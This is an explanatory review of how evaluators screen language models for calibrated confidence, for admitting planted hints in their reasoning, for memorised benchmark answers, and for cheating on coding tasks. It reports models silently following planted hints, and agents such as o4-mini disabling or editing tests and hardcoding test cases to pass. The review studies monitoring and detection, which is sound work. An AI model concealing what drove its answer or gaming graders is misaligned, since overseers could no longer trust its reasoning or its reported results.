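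An evaluator can avoid asking a model for its confidence by reading the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, but this measure also depends on format. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when reading its probability. The average AUROC of the probabilities was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702 both times, so it did better than the probabilities only after the bare question. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of text clearly reversed which measure ranked the answers better.

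### How the April version went wrong

The November paper replaces its first version and two companion papers from April, Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) and *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026). Because 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 were mislogged, the April papers described the model's confidence as inverted (higher when it was wrong). Removing the free-text questions changes R1's table as follows.

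| | April: correct | April: wrong | November: correct | November: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 24 | 71 | 24 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 423 | 6 | 422 | 6 |

In April, R1 seemed to withdraw 95% of its correct answers and 8% of its wrong ones, a contrast of +87 points. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right was −0.80. R1 had actually withdrawn all six of its real errors, which are too few for the screen to compute a contrast. It is still classed as Invalid, but there is no longer evidence that its keep-or-withdraw decisions were inverted.

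A weaker hint of inversion remains in R1's bets. Each model was also asked whether it would bet on its answer, and R1 bet on five of its six errors but only 39% of its correct answers. With only six errors, this pattern could easily change in a larger sample.

A similar error affected the first version of the atlas. When the parser could not find a confidence in a response, it filled in 50, and it did this for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 responses. Cacioli had described the resulting AUROC of 0.530 as an unusual failure of the model, but on the 518 usable responses the AUROC is 0.800. The default values would also have changed the screen's verdict on the model from Valid to Invalid, because at a cut-off of 90 they would have counted about 65% of its correct answers as withdrawn. The missing confidences were not spread evenly over subjects, so the remaining responses may not be representative.

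The April rules classified a model as Valid if it crossed no threshold, even if its decisions had nothing to do with correctness. When Cacioli simulated a model that kept a random 80% of its answers, the screen classified it as Valid, and Cacioli counted this as a success. The November rules require evidence that decisions track correctness, and they classify such a model as Valid in only 2% to 3% of simulations.

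### A validation that used its own data

In the third April paper, Cacioli found an average AUROC of 0.624 for Valid models and 0.357 for Invalid ones. The difference of 2.81 standard deviations is very large, but the AUROCs came from the same 20 models, the same 524 questions and largely the same decisions as the verdicts, so the comparison was not an independent test of whether the verdicts predict something useful.

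For a signal with only two values, the overlap is complete:

AUROC = (1 − contrast) / 2.

A model with a strongly negative contrast must have a high AUROC, and a model with a positive contrast must have one below 0.5. The April paper added the answers to the betting question, which made this relationship less exact but did not make the two measures independent. R1's refusals further inflated the gap in mean AUROC between the groups. R1 had an AUROC of 0.031, while the other two Invalid models averaged 0.520. Without R1, the gap shrinks from 0.267 to 0.104.

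Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data first to choose or characterise groups and then to draw conclusions about them. Medical researchers use a related term, incorporation bias, when the test under evaluation is part of the standard used to judge it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the test look more accurate than it is.

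Cacioli tried to guard against the problem by screening the models on half of the questions and computing their AUROCs on the other half. The effect remained large, at 1.77 standard deviations. But according to the November correction, this analysis used fixed labels for the models instead of new verdicts from each half. Even a correct split would mainly have shown that the models behaved consistently across similar questions. A stronger test would fix the verdicts first, then check on new questions whether withholding low-confidence answers reduces errors more for Valid models than for the others.

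The November version does not claim to be validated, but Cacioli chose its new rules using the same data that they now classify. The size of any resulting bias is unknown. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this kind of bias for a depression questionnaire. Choosing the best cut-off within a sample of 100 people overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 points for a sample of 1,000. Twenty models are a small sample by this standard, although Cacioli left the main thresholds unchanged and made the other changes to correct faults, not to improve a score.

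### Seven small models with "Invalid" confidence

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) applied the April rules to seven small models that answered 524 trivia questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 50, the rules classified all seven as Invalid. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers. Yet their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so every model's confidence ranked answers at least slightly better than chance.

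Both results can be true because the screen treats confidences of 55 and 100 as the same, while the AUROC uses the difference between them. If at least 95% of a model's errors have a confidence of 50 or more, splitting its answers at 50 can give an AUROC of at most 0.525. Anything above this must come from differences among confidences on the same side of the cut-off, such as 80 on one answer and 95 on another. Withholding such a model's answers below 50 gains almost nothing, but sending its least confident tenth of answers to a person might help.

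Cacioli argues that no rescaling can recover the information lost when confidences cluster at the top of the scale. That is true for answers with identical confidence, but the AUROCs show that the models did not give every answer the same confidence. The paper did not report verdicts at higher cut-offs, where larger models had mostly passed.

The study also tested ten verbal categories for confidence instead of numbers. Accuracy had been between 59% and 76% with the numeric prompt, but fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The new prompt told the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, so some models may have returned a category and no answer. Because accuracy fell so far, the experiment can't show whether categories would have produced better confidence ratings.

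The seven numeric verdicts stayed the same in random halves of the questions, while most of the verdicts on the 452 two-option questions did not. The seven models made many more errors and were far from most of the boundaries. But their verdicts also relied on an old rule that made a model Invalid whenever more than 95% of its answers fell on one side of the cut-off. The November version dropped this rule because a model that is nearly always right can have good reason to keep more than 95% of its answers. The lowest kept-error rate among the seven was 94.9%, just under the threshold, so at least one of them would no longer be Invalid for blanket confidence.

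The paper supports its use of the screen by citing the validation that Cacioli has since withdrawn, including the averages of 0.357 and 0.624. The paper's simplest evidence is that two of the seven models never stated a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers. That finding does not depend on the withdrawn validation or on the old rules.

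## Do screens agree on whether a model admits using a hint?

A model that copies an answer from its prompt may admit it in its written reasoning, and several kinds of screen look for such admissions. In March 2026, Young compared three of these screens on the same 10,276 answers. The screens found admissions in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the answers.

### The hint test

To test these screens, evaluators need answers that they know came from a shortcut. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a screen checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

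The 10,276 answers come from a companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and used five kinds of written hint.

| Hint type | What the prompt tells the model | A phrase that counts as acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | "professor suggests" |
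| Consistency | The model chose C in an earlier conversation | "my previous answer" |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list C as the answer key | "metadata shows" |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects C | "string match" |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed C | "answer key database" |

The models switched to the hinted option in about a third of the runs. A sixth hint moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text, so the comparison of screens excludes it.

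Some switches may be coincidences, in which case the model had no hint use to admit. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured the rate of such coincidences for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When the model answered questions again without a hint, 5.2% of its answers matched the option the hint would have named, compared with 86.0% when the prompt called that option correct. At that rate, coincidences would make up about 15% of Young's switches. The true share is probably lower, because Young turned off random sampling.

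### Three screens for one admission

Young's simplest screen searches for 38 text patterns, 34 of which cover these five hint types, and counts any match as an acknowledgement. The pipeline accepts these matches and sends the remaining cases to a panel of three LLM judges (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), which decides by majority. Claude Sonnet 4 also judges all the cases on its own.

The panel and Sonnet used the same prompt to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on the hint and doesn't just mention it. The judge must answer no if the model brings up the hint only to dismiss it, question it or verify it independently.

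Nearly all of these answers came from a hint, so each acknowledgement rate is roughly the sensitivity of a screen that flags an answer when the model admits using a hint. The comparison can't measure specificity, because Young did not run the screens on the roughly 19,600 hinted runs where the model didn't switch. A model might mention the professor just as often when it ignores the advice, in which case a mention would be poor evidence that the model had used the hint.

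The pattern search and the pipeline agree partly by construction, because they can differ only on cases the panel adds. Their overall rates imply 91.8% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.76. Young writes that the pattern search and Sonnet agree more closely with each other than either does with the pipeline. This is true of their overall rates, which are 4.7 points apart, but not of their verdicts on individual cases. Sonnet and the pipeline give the same verdict on 73.1% of cases, so Sonnet and the pattern search can agree on at most about 81%, which is less than the 91.8% for the pattern search and the pipeline.

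It is also unclear how much the panel adds to the pattern search. Young's breakdown by model matches the reported 74.4% for the pattern search, but the breakdown by hint type averages 81.9%. If the higher figure is right, the panel adds less than one percentage point. The published counts for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent with each other, so these two can be compared more closely.

### Two kinds of disagreement

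In the table below, a screen accepts a case if it finds an acknowledgement. The maximum kappas and odds ratios are calculated from Young's counts.

| Hint type | Both accept | Only pipeline | Only Sonnet | Neither | Kappa | Maximum kappa | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33 |
| Consistency | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
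| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 5.3 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 8.7 |
| Unethical | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 9.4 |
| All | 6,439 | 2,046 | 722 | 1,069 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.7 |

By kappa, the screens agree most on grader hints and least on sycophancy hints. But the pipeline accepted 97.3% of the sycophancy cases and Sonnet accepted 53.9%, which limits kappa to at most 0.064. The actual value is 0.060. Sonnet accepted 2 of the 56 cases that the pipeline rejected, and would have accepted about 30 if its verdicts were unrelated to the pipeline's. On these hints, the two screens therefore differ almost entirely in strictness, like the invented screens R and S.

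On grader hints, the pipeline accepts 80.6% of cases and Sonnet accepts 77.7%, so kappa could have reached 0.91. The pipeline accepts 313 cases that Sonnet rejects, and Sonnet accepts 230 that the pipeline rejects. Like screens P and Q, the two are about equally strict but disagree over which cases contain an acknowledgement.

Kappa is lower for sycophancy than for grader hints, but the odds ratio is higher, at 33 compared with about 9. The sycophancy odds ratio depends heavily on the two cases that only Sonnet accepted, and its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 138. With eight such cases instead of two, it would be about 8. It is therefore uncertain which hint type has the higher odds ratio, but the low kappa for sycophancy is not evidence that the screens' verdicts are unrelated.

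For consistency hints, kappa is 0.11, also "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale, but it could have been as high as 0.40, and the odds ratio is only 2.0. The pipeline accepts nearly twice as many cases as Sonnet, and its verdict also only weakly predicts Sonnet's.

A difference in strictness can still matter a lot to someone studying concealment, who needs the cases where the model doesn't acknowledge the hint. For sycophancy hints, the pipeline flags 56 such cases and Sonnet flags 937, and 54 of these are flagged by both. Positive agreement on unacknowledged cases is 11%, compared with 54% for grader hints.

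### Mention and dependence

Young attributes the disagreement to two definitions of acknowledgement. The pattern search detects mentions of the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the model gives the hint as a reason for its answer. In one of Young's examples, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason.

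This explains the sycophancy results well. A model can hardly present a hint as its reason without mentioning it, so almost every response that shows dependence on the hint should also mention it. But the counts would be the same if both screens measured one property with different cut-offs. The pipeline gives only a yes or no, so an evaluator can't test this possibility by tightening the pipeline's cut-off.

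The definitions also affect how to interpret the published rates. Sonnet rejected 46% of the sycophancy cases, but the pipeline found an acknowledgement in 883 of those 937 cases, usually because a pattern matched. The reasoning mentioned the professor in most of them, so the 46% rate does not show that the models often hid the professor's advice.

The difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it cannot explain the 722 cases that only Sonnet accepted, because the pipeline rejects a case only after its panel has considered the same "load-bearing" question that Sonnet answers. Sonnet accepted 40% of the cases that the panel rejected, so the judges often disagreed even when they had the same definition.

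One possible cause is that the judges saw different parts of the reasoning. Young cut the text to 4,000 characters for the panel, apparently keeping the beginning, and to 8,000 for Sonnet, keeping the beginning and the end. A later paper on the same runs, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), reports median reasoning lengths of more than 4,200 tokens, or very roughly 17,000 characters, so the panel would have seen less than a quarter of a typical text. Models sometimes switch to the hinted answer only at the end. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that A was correct, noticed that the answer key listed C, and chose C. A judge that saw only the beginning could miss the switch.

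Reasoning length doesn't explain the pattern across models, though. Sonnet accepted more cases than the pipeline did for both OLMo-3.1-32B, which writes long reasoning, and Seed-1.6-Flash, which writes short reasoning. Giving the panel and Sonnet identical text would test the explanation directly.

Young had no human labels and used agreement between the classifiers as a consistency check instead. If the pipeline and Sonnet are meant to answer the same question, one of them is wrong in each of their 2,768 disagreements, so at least one of them is wrong on 1,384 or more cases, about 13% of the total. If they answer different questions, both could be right on every case. People could help settle this by labelling a sample twice, once for whether the reasoning mentions the hint and once for whether it gives the hint as a reason.

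### Which model is the most open?

The choice of screen changes which models appear to admit using hints most often. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 by the pipeline, with 98.9% of its cases accepted, but seventh by Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth by the pipeline and third by Sonnet. Young's companion study describes the rankings as stable, which is mostly true for the other ten models. Leaving out Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B raises the rank correlation between the two screens from 0.67 to 0.93.

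Qwen3.5-27B's rank also depends on how the evaluator combines the hint types. Sonnet accepted 96.4% of its grader cases but 24.2% of its sycophancy cases. The overall rate gives more weight to the hints that changed more of a model's answers. If each hint type counts equally, Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to third with the same screen.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's figures for the same model are 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the pipeline. The gap can't be attributed to the screens alone, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's instructions were different, and the version of R1 may have changed.

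### Other definitions, and checks against people

Later studies in 2026 still use incompatible definitions. The judge prompt in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) is deliberately lenient and counts any sign that the model knew about the hint, even if the model rejects the hint or treats the hinted option as something to check. Under Young's prompt, the judge must answer no if the model mentions the hint only to reject or check it, so the two prompts would produce opposite verdicts on the same text.

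*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses only text patterns, some of which take context into account. For example, "according to" counts only when it refers to a source of the hint, such as the professor, and not to a formula. Another pattern matches words like "discrepancy" within 120 characters of a reference to the hint. Such rules reduce accidental matches, but they still detect mentions of the hint rather than dependence on it.

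LLM judges can agree closely with people when the definition of admitting a hint is narrow. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1 mark each sentence in a text that restated a planted medical claim or referred to a planted answer. Reaching the planted answer without referring to it did not count. On 100 texts, a person who had not seen the judge's labels agreed with them at a kappa of 0.94. Kappa was 1.00 for planted answers and 0.85 for planted claims, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary medical reasoning.

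In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a judge that classified models' later explanations matched the majority of three annotators on 93.6% of 500 cases. The most common disagreements involved weak, indirect references to the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), the judge agreed with manual labels only 80% of the time. The two studies used different judges, hints and texts, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the definition of admitting to using a hint. They do show that agreement can be higher than in Young's comparison.

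Checking for a mention of the hint and asking an LLM judge also give different results in newer data. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted answers in metadata and asked a judge whether the reasoning referred to or relied on them. They tested three successive training stages of an OLMo-3 model. Among the cases where the model followed the hint and the judge found no acknowledgement, the reasoning mentioned the metadata in 48%, 57% and 76%, respectively. A screen that accepts any mention of the metadata would reverse all of those verdicts, sometimes wrongly, because at the final stage the model often referred to a different metadata field, a success rate, rather than the planted answer.

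The same paper uses different criteria for simple and complex hints. To follow a complex hint, the model has to do a calculation, such as converting letters to numbers and adding them. For these hints, the judge checks whether the reasoning contains the calculation, not whether it refers to a hint. Most of the eleven models in the main experiment concealed their use of complex hints less often than their use of simple ones. That fits the paper's argument that hard calculations force a model to write down what it is doing, but some of the difference could come from the change in criteria.

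### The text that the screen reads

Applying the same screen to a different text can change the result more than switching screens. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched for single keywords in the models' reasoning and, separately, in the answers shown to users. Keywords appeared in 87.8% of the reasoning texts and 32.8% of the answers. Only 48 of 10,506 cases had one in the answer alone. Kappa between the two sets of verdicts is 0.11 and, given those rates, could not have exceeded 0.13, so the disagreement again comes almost entirely from how often the screen finds an acknowledgement in each text.

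Sycophancy was the most openly acknowledged of the five hints by this count, since only 2.4% of cases had no keyword in either text, but it was the second least acknowledged by Sonnet's count. The keyword search probably produces some false positives, because its list includes "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning. A missing keyword doesn't always indicate concealment either. GPT-OSS-120B used no keyword in any of 819 answers, but many of those answers were just a letter.

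Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still reflect how the model reached its answer. In their tests of small models, at least 80% of the switches came without an acknowledgement of the hint. But when they sampled the reasoning repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this to mean that single explanations are incomplete. Yet 16 attempts would also give about 90% if each had the same 13% chance of mentioning the professor, and a screen that reads one attempt would still miss the hint most of the time.

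An experiment supports their broader objection. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning texts in which the 14-billion-parameter R1 had adopted a planted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each text at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and let the model continue. When the hint had been a false medical claim, the model typically became more likely than not to give the planted answer after about 35% of the original reasoning, compared with about 72% when the hint had only named an answer. The late rise for named answers may be partly normal, because reasoning tends to settle on an answer near the end and the study had no comparison with unhinted reasoning. The early rise for false claims suggests that they had shaped the reasoning even though the model never repeated them.

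A screen can look for signs that a hint influenced an answer even if the model doesn't admit using it. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked an LLM judge to detect whether misleading context had corrupted an answer. When the judge read an open model's reasoning and had guidance on what corrupted reasoning looks like, it caught 78% of corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. From the visible responses alone, it caught at most 32%.

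## Do tests for memorised benchmark answers agree?

An evaluator who plants a hint knows what the model might have copied, but a model can also recall an answer from its training data, which developers rarely publish. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) found that none of the top ten models on one leaderboard had disclosed training data (*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*). Evaluators therefore usually have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test item.

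### How a recalled answer raises a score

Copies of public benchmarks appear on websites, in code repositories and in other datasets, and developers collect training text from the same places. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token of that text. If a question and its answer appear together often enough, the model can return the answer when given the question, without solving the problem. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and recalls the answers to a random 30% would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%.

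Higher scores from memorised test items may not carry over to other items, or even to the same items in another format. For *Hubble* (2025), researchers trained open models on text with test items inserted a known number of times, and twin models on text without them. On three benchmarks, a single copy of an item raised some models' accuracy on it, but accuracy on unseen items from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve. For WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark, they inserted some items as multiple-choice questions. The more copies a model had seen, the worse it did on the fill-in-the-blank version of those items.

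Researchers call all of this contamination, but the word covers three different claims.

| Claim | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|
| The item was in the training data | A search of that data |
| The model memorised the item | The model reproduces wording that it could not have guessed |
| The item's presence inflated the score | A comparison with a twin model that never saw the item |

A question can be in the training data without the model memorising it. Memorising a question may also leave the score unchanged, for instance if the model could have solved it anyway. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls it surprisingly difficult to define which examples count as contaminated, and judges measures of text overlap by how they relate to scores.

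### Five screens and what else can trigger them

A text-overlap screen splits each test item into short runs of words and searches the training data for them, so it requires access to that data. It can flag common phrases that match by coincidence, and it misses reworded copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports widespread reworded duplicates of benchmark items in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, although its developers had tried to filter out duplicates.

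Probability screens need the probability that the model assigns to each token of the item. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over the whole text and is higher when they are lower. Min-K% Prob averages over only the least likely tokens, often the lowest fifth, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability. On both measures, simple or formulaic text resembles text the model has seen in training. When Fu and colleagues took seen and unseen texts from different subject areas, the result depended mainly on which areas they compared.

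A completion screen needs only the model's output. The evaluator shows the model the first part of an item and compares its continuation with the actual ending. Predictable endings can trigger this screen. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested seven models on 60 recent problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. With the last fifth of each problem hidden, the models reproduced the ending exactly in 8.6% of cases. The rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is hidden. When Anand hid at least 40% of each problem, there were no exact matches.

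An order screen compares the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice question as published with the probability it assigns after the options are shuffled. Four options have 24 possible orders, so the published order should have the highest probability about 4% of the time by chance. But question writers often sort numbers by size or put "none of the above" last, which can make the published order more probable even if the model hasn't memorised the question. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to the order of questions in a dataset. Both versions require access to the model's probabilities.

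Finally, an evaluator can reword the items or write new ones and look for a drop in score. This requires only the model's answers, but the score may drop because the new items are harder. The test can also miss contamination. In the Olmo 3 study, training on reworded duplicates also raised accuracy on other items from the same benchmark, so the score might drop little or not at all on new items in the same style.

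All five screens look for traces of training, so they would miss an agent that finds the answers on the web during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls this search-time contamination.

### Comparisons that found little agreement

An early comparison, *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024), tested five screens on eight benchmarks and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The screens were a completion screen, Min-K% Prob, a question-order test and two quizzes. One quiz asked the model to tell the original item from versions with synonyms swapped in, and the other asked which item came next in the dataset. Two of the screens need probabilities that only the Llama models provided. The highest correlation between any two screens was 0.32, between Min-K% Prob and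 the synonym quiz.

Even that correlation indicates disagreement. The paper's Min-K% values are positive, which log-probabilities cannot be, so their sign must have been reversed, and a higher value means less familiar text. The correlation recalculated from the published values is about 0.34, which confirms that it is positive. The quiz therefore tended to indicate contamination where Min-K% Prob indicated the opposite.

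Samuel and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on known shares of six benchmarks, with step-by-step solutions in place of the original answers. Every Min-K% value then fell, which surprised them. A fall is the expected result on the reversed scale, because the text has become more probable. But the values fell almost as much on test splits that the model had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Share of training split used | Fall on training split | Fall on unused test split |
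|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 50% | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| DROP | 50% | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| GSM8K | 25% | 1.75 | 1.65 |

Fine-tuning had apparently made the model more familiar with this whole type of text. The training splits also contained many items the model had not seen, which would dilute any effect of memorisation. The synonym quiz did worse, with accuracy on the GSM8K training split falling from 60% to 37% after the model had trained on a quarter of that split.

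In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested four models on three benchmarks of questions about medical images. Of the twelve model–benchmark pairs, the question-order test flagged two and a probability screen flagged two others, which gives a kappa of −0.20. To check for false flags, they also ran both tests on BLIP-2, an older general model with no documented training on medical questions. BLIP-2 triggered the probability screen on the benchmark where that screen had raised both of its flags. It also triggered the order test on PathVQA, probably because that benchmark groups its questions by source image. Only one of the four original flags survived this check, the one for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE.

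On another dataset, OmniMedVQA, the order test flagged all five models that Xu and colleagues were auditing but not BLIP-2, while the probability screen flagged none. The probability screen compares each model with the median of the others, so it is poor at detecting exposure that most of them share. The disagreement may therefore come from the probability screen's design, even if both screens measure the same thing.

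### Why known training data is needed

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against treating differences between contamination screens as disagreements about the model before checking what each screen can observe. But screens can also differ because they are inaccurate. Suppose half of the items were in the training data, and two screens each classify 55% of both the seen and the unseen items correctly, with independent errors. Their kappa would be only 0.01, even though they use the same definition of contamination. An evaluator who doesn't know what was in the training data cannot tell this case from one in which two accurate screens measure different things.

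Tests on models with public training data suggest that many screens are weak at detecting items from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model reads most of its text. Fu and colleagues compared seen and unseen texts for two such model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, using perplexity, Min-K% Prob and measures of how predictable each next token was to the model. The screens' average AUROC ranged from 0.49 on the worst pretraining dataset to 0.53 on the best, where 0.5 is chance.

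A screen for memorised answers can be nearly useless for an item that appeared once in the training data and very accurate for one that appeared dozens of times. *Hubble* randomly assigned how many copies of each item to insert, so seen and unseen items did not differ systematically in other ways. For MMLU questions in the largest model, a refined version of Min-K% Prob had an AUROC of 0.58 after one copy, 0.73 after four, 0.94 after 16 and 0.99 after 64.

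Differences in what the screens measure become clearer when items leave a strong trace. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models on 100 benchmark items and tested whether screens could distinguish those items from 100 clean ones. One screen, CDD, generates 50 answers with some randomness and checks how many nearly match the model's most probable answer. The table shows the accuracy of three screens for the largest model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

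| Weights trained | Copies of each item | Text overlap | Perplexity | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.2% | 10 | 100% | 78% | 51% |
| About 6% | 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| About 6% | 10 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| All | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 10 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Text overlap is perfect by construction, because Sela had put the items in the data. In the fourth row, perplexity also separates every seen item from every unseen one, while CDD does no better than chance. The items had changed the model's probabilities, but the model did not yet give nearly the same output each time. CDD is a poor screen for whether items were in the data, though it may correctly indicate that the model had not learned to recite the solutions. Sela chose the cut-offs on the same items used for testing, so accuracies just above 50% mean little, but this can't explain a gap as large as the one in the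 fourth row.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten screens after fine-tuning a Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.89. The best screen compared the model's probabilities with those of a reference model. It assumed access to similar training data, which an outside evaluator may not have.

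### When the screens judge whole datasets

Screens can combine weak evidence from many items to judge a whole dataset. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such screens on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, counting uncertain ones as errors.

One screen, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several probability scores and compares the suspect dataset with a reference set the model was not trained on. Another, CoDeC, puts an example from the same dataset before each item and counts how often this lowers the probability the model assigns to the item. Examples usually raise the probability of unfamiliar material, so a high count suggests that the model was trained on the dataset.

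On parts of Pythia's training corpus, Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC flagged all 32 as training data, although half were test splits that the models had not trained on. The paper that introduced CoDeC, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), reports an AUROC of 0.999 for separating training datasets from unseen ones. The two CoDeC results are compatible because CoDeC also responds to training on related data, and the test splits closely resembled the training splits. Its flags on the test splits were wrong, but they arguably reflected the models' training on very similar text.

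Definitions explain the results on OLMo 2 less well. Its training data included the training split of GSM8K but, according to Zarzecki and colleagues, neither split of MMLU or DROP. For each of three model sizes, Dataset Inference flagged the training split of all three benchmarks and none of the test splits. Its flags probably reflect differences between the splits rather than exposure. CoDeC gave a definite verdict in 15 of the 18 cases and agreed with Dataset Inference in six of those, for a kappa of −0.17. The third screen, which generates its own reference text, got 13 of 15 verdicts right, but a screen that never flagged anything would have got 12 right.

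### Exposure without recitation

The completion screen and the text-overlap screen can also disagree on individual problems. Anand searched for passages from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in a web-text corpus and in the full training data of OLMo 2, as a stand-in for Olmo 3's training data, which isn't indexed. A completion screen that accepts close matches flagged Olmo 3 on 1 of the 28 problems found in the web text and on 16 of the 163 found in neither corpus. If the flags reflected exposure, the rate should be higher for the problems found in the web text. But 28 problems and a stand-in for the real data are too little evidence to conclude that exposure makes a flag less likely.

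Anand's better control compared models from different families on the same item. Qwen2.5-7B came close to the hidden ending on 22.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and on 11.4% when Anand also required that models from other families typically fail to do so. The same requirement reduced Olmo 3's rate from 8.0% to 1.6%, so most of Olmo 3's flags probably came from predictable endings.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%. Anand suggests that such a model may keep the benefit of contamination after losing the exact wording, but did not compare its score with that of an otherwise identical uncontaminated model. Wang and colleagues found that further training weakened most of the signals that screens rely on but left most of the score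 inflation in place.

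## Do tests, file checks and LLM judges catch the same cheating?

An agent that cheats usually leaves edited files, odd code or a log of suspicious commands, whereas a model that recalls a memorised answer leaves little trace. Evaluators can search this evidence with extra tests, fixed rules or an LLM judge. These screens often flag different runs, and the best one varies between studies. In one comparison, an LLM judge caught all 55 known cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. In another, a small trained classifier outperformed every LLM judge.

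### Passing without doing the task

Hamin and Edelman divide successful cheating into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without fulfilling the task's purpose. CAISI found both on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the library and read how its developers had fixed the bug. o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of repairing the code.

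Many attempts to cheat fail. SWE-bench Verified restores the original tests before scoring, so o4-mini gained nothing from the eight times it edited them. It did pass five tasks by removing checks from the program or adding logic for particular test cases. A screen for edited test files would flag the eight ineffective edits but miss the five cases where cheating worked.

### Three kinds of screen

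A held-out test screen flags a program that passes all the visible tests but fails at least one test that the agent never sees. File and action rules flag particular events, such as a change to a test file or a command that contacts the internet. An LLM judge reads the program, the transcript or both, and decides whether the agent cheated.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers. The visible tests use 7, 12 and 13, and the held-out tests use 11 and 20.

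| What the agent does | Held-out tests | Check for edited test files | LLM judge that reads only the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the answers for 7, 12 and 13 into the function | flag | no flag | probably flags |
| Treats every odd number as prime | no flag | no flag | may see an honest mistake |
| Changes the tests to accept any answer | flag if the function is wrong | flag | may see nothing unusual |

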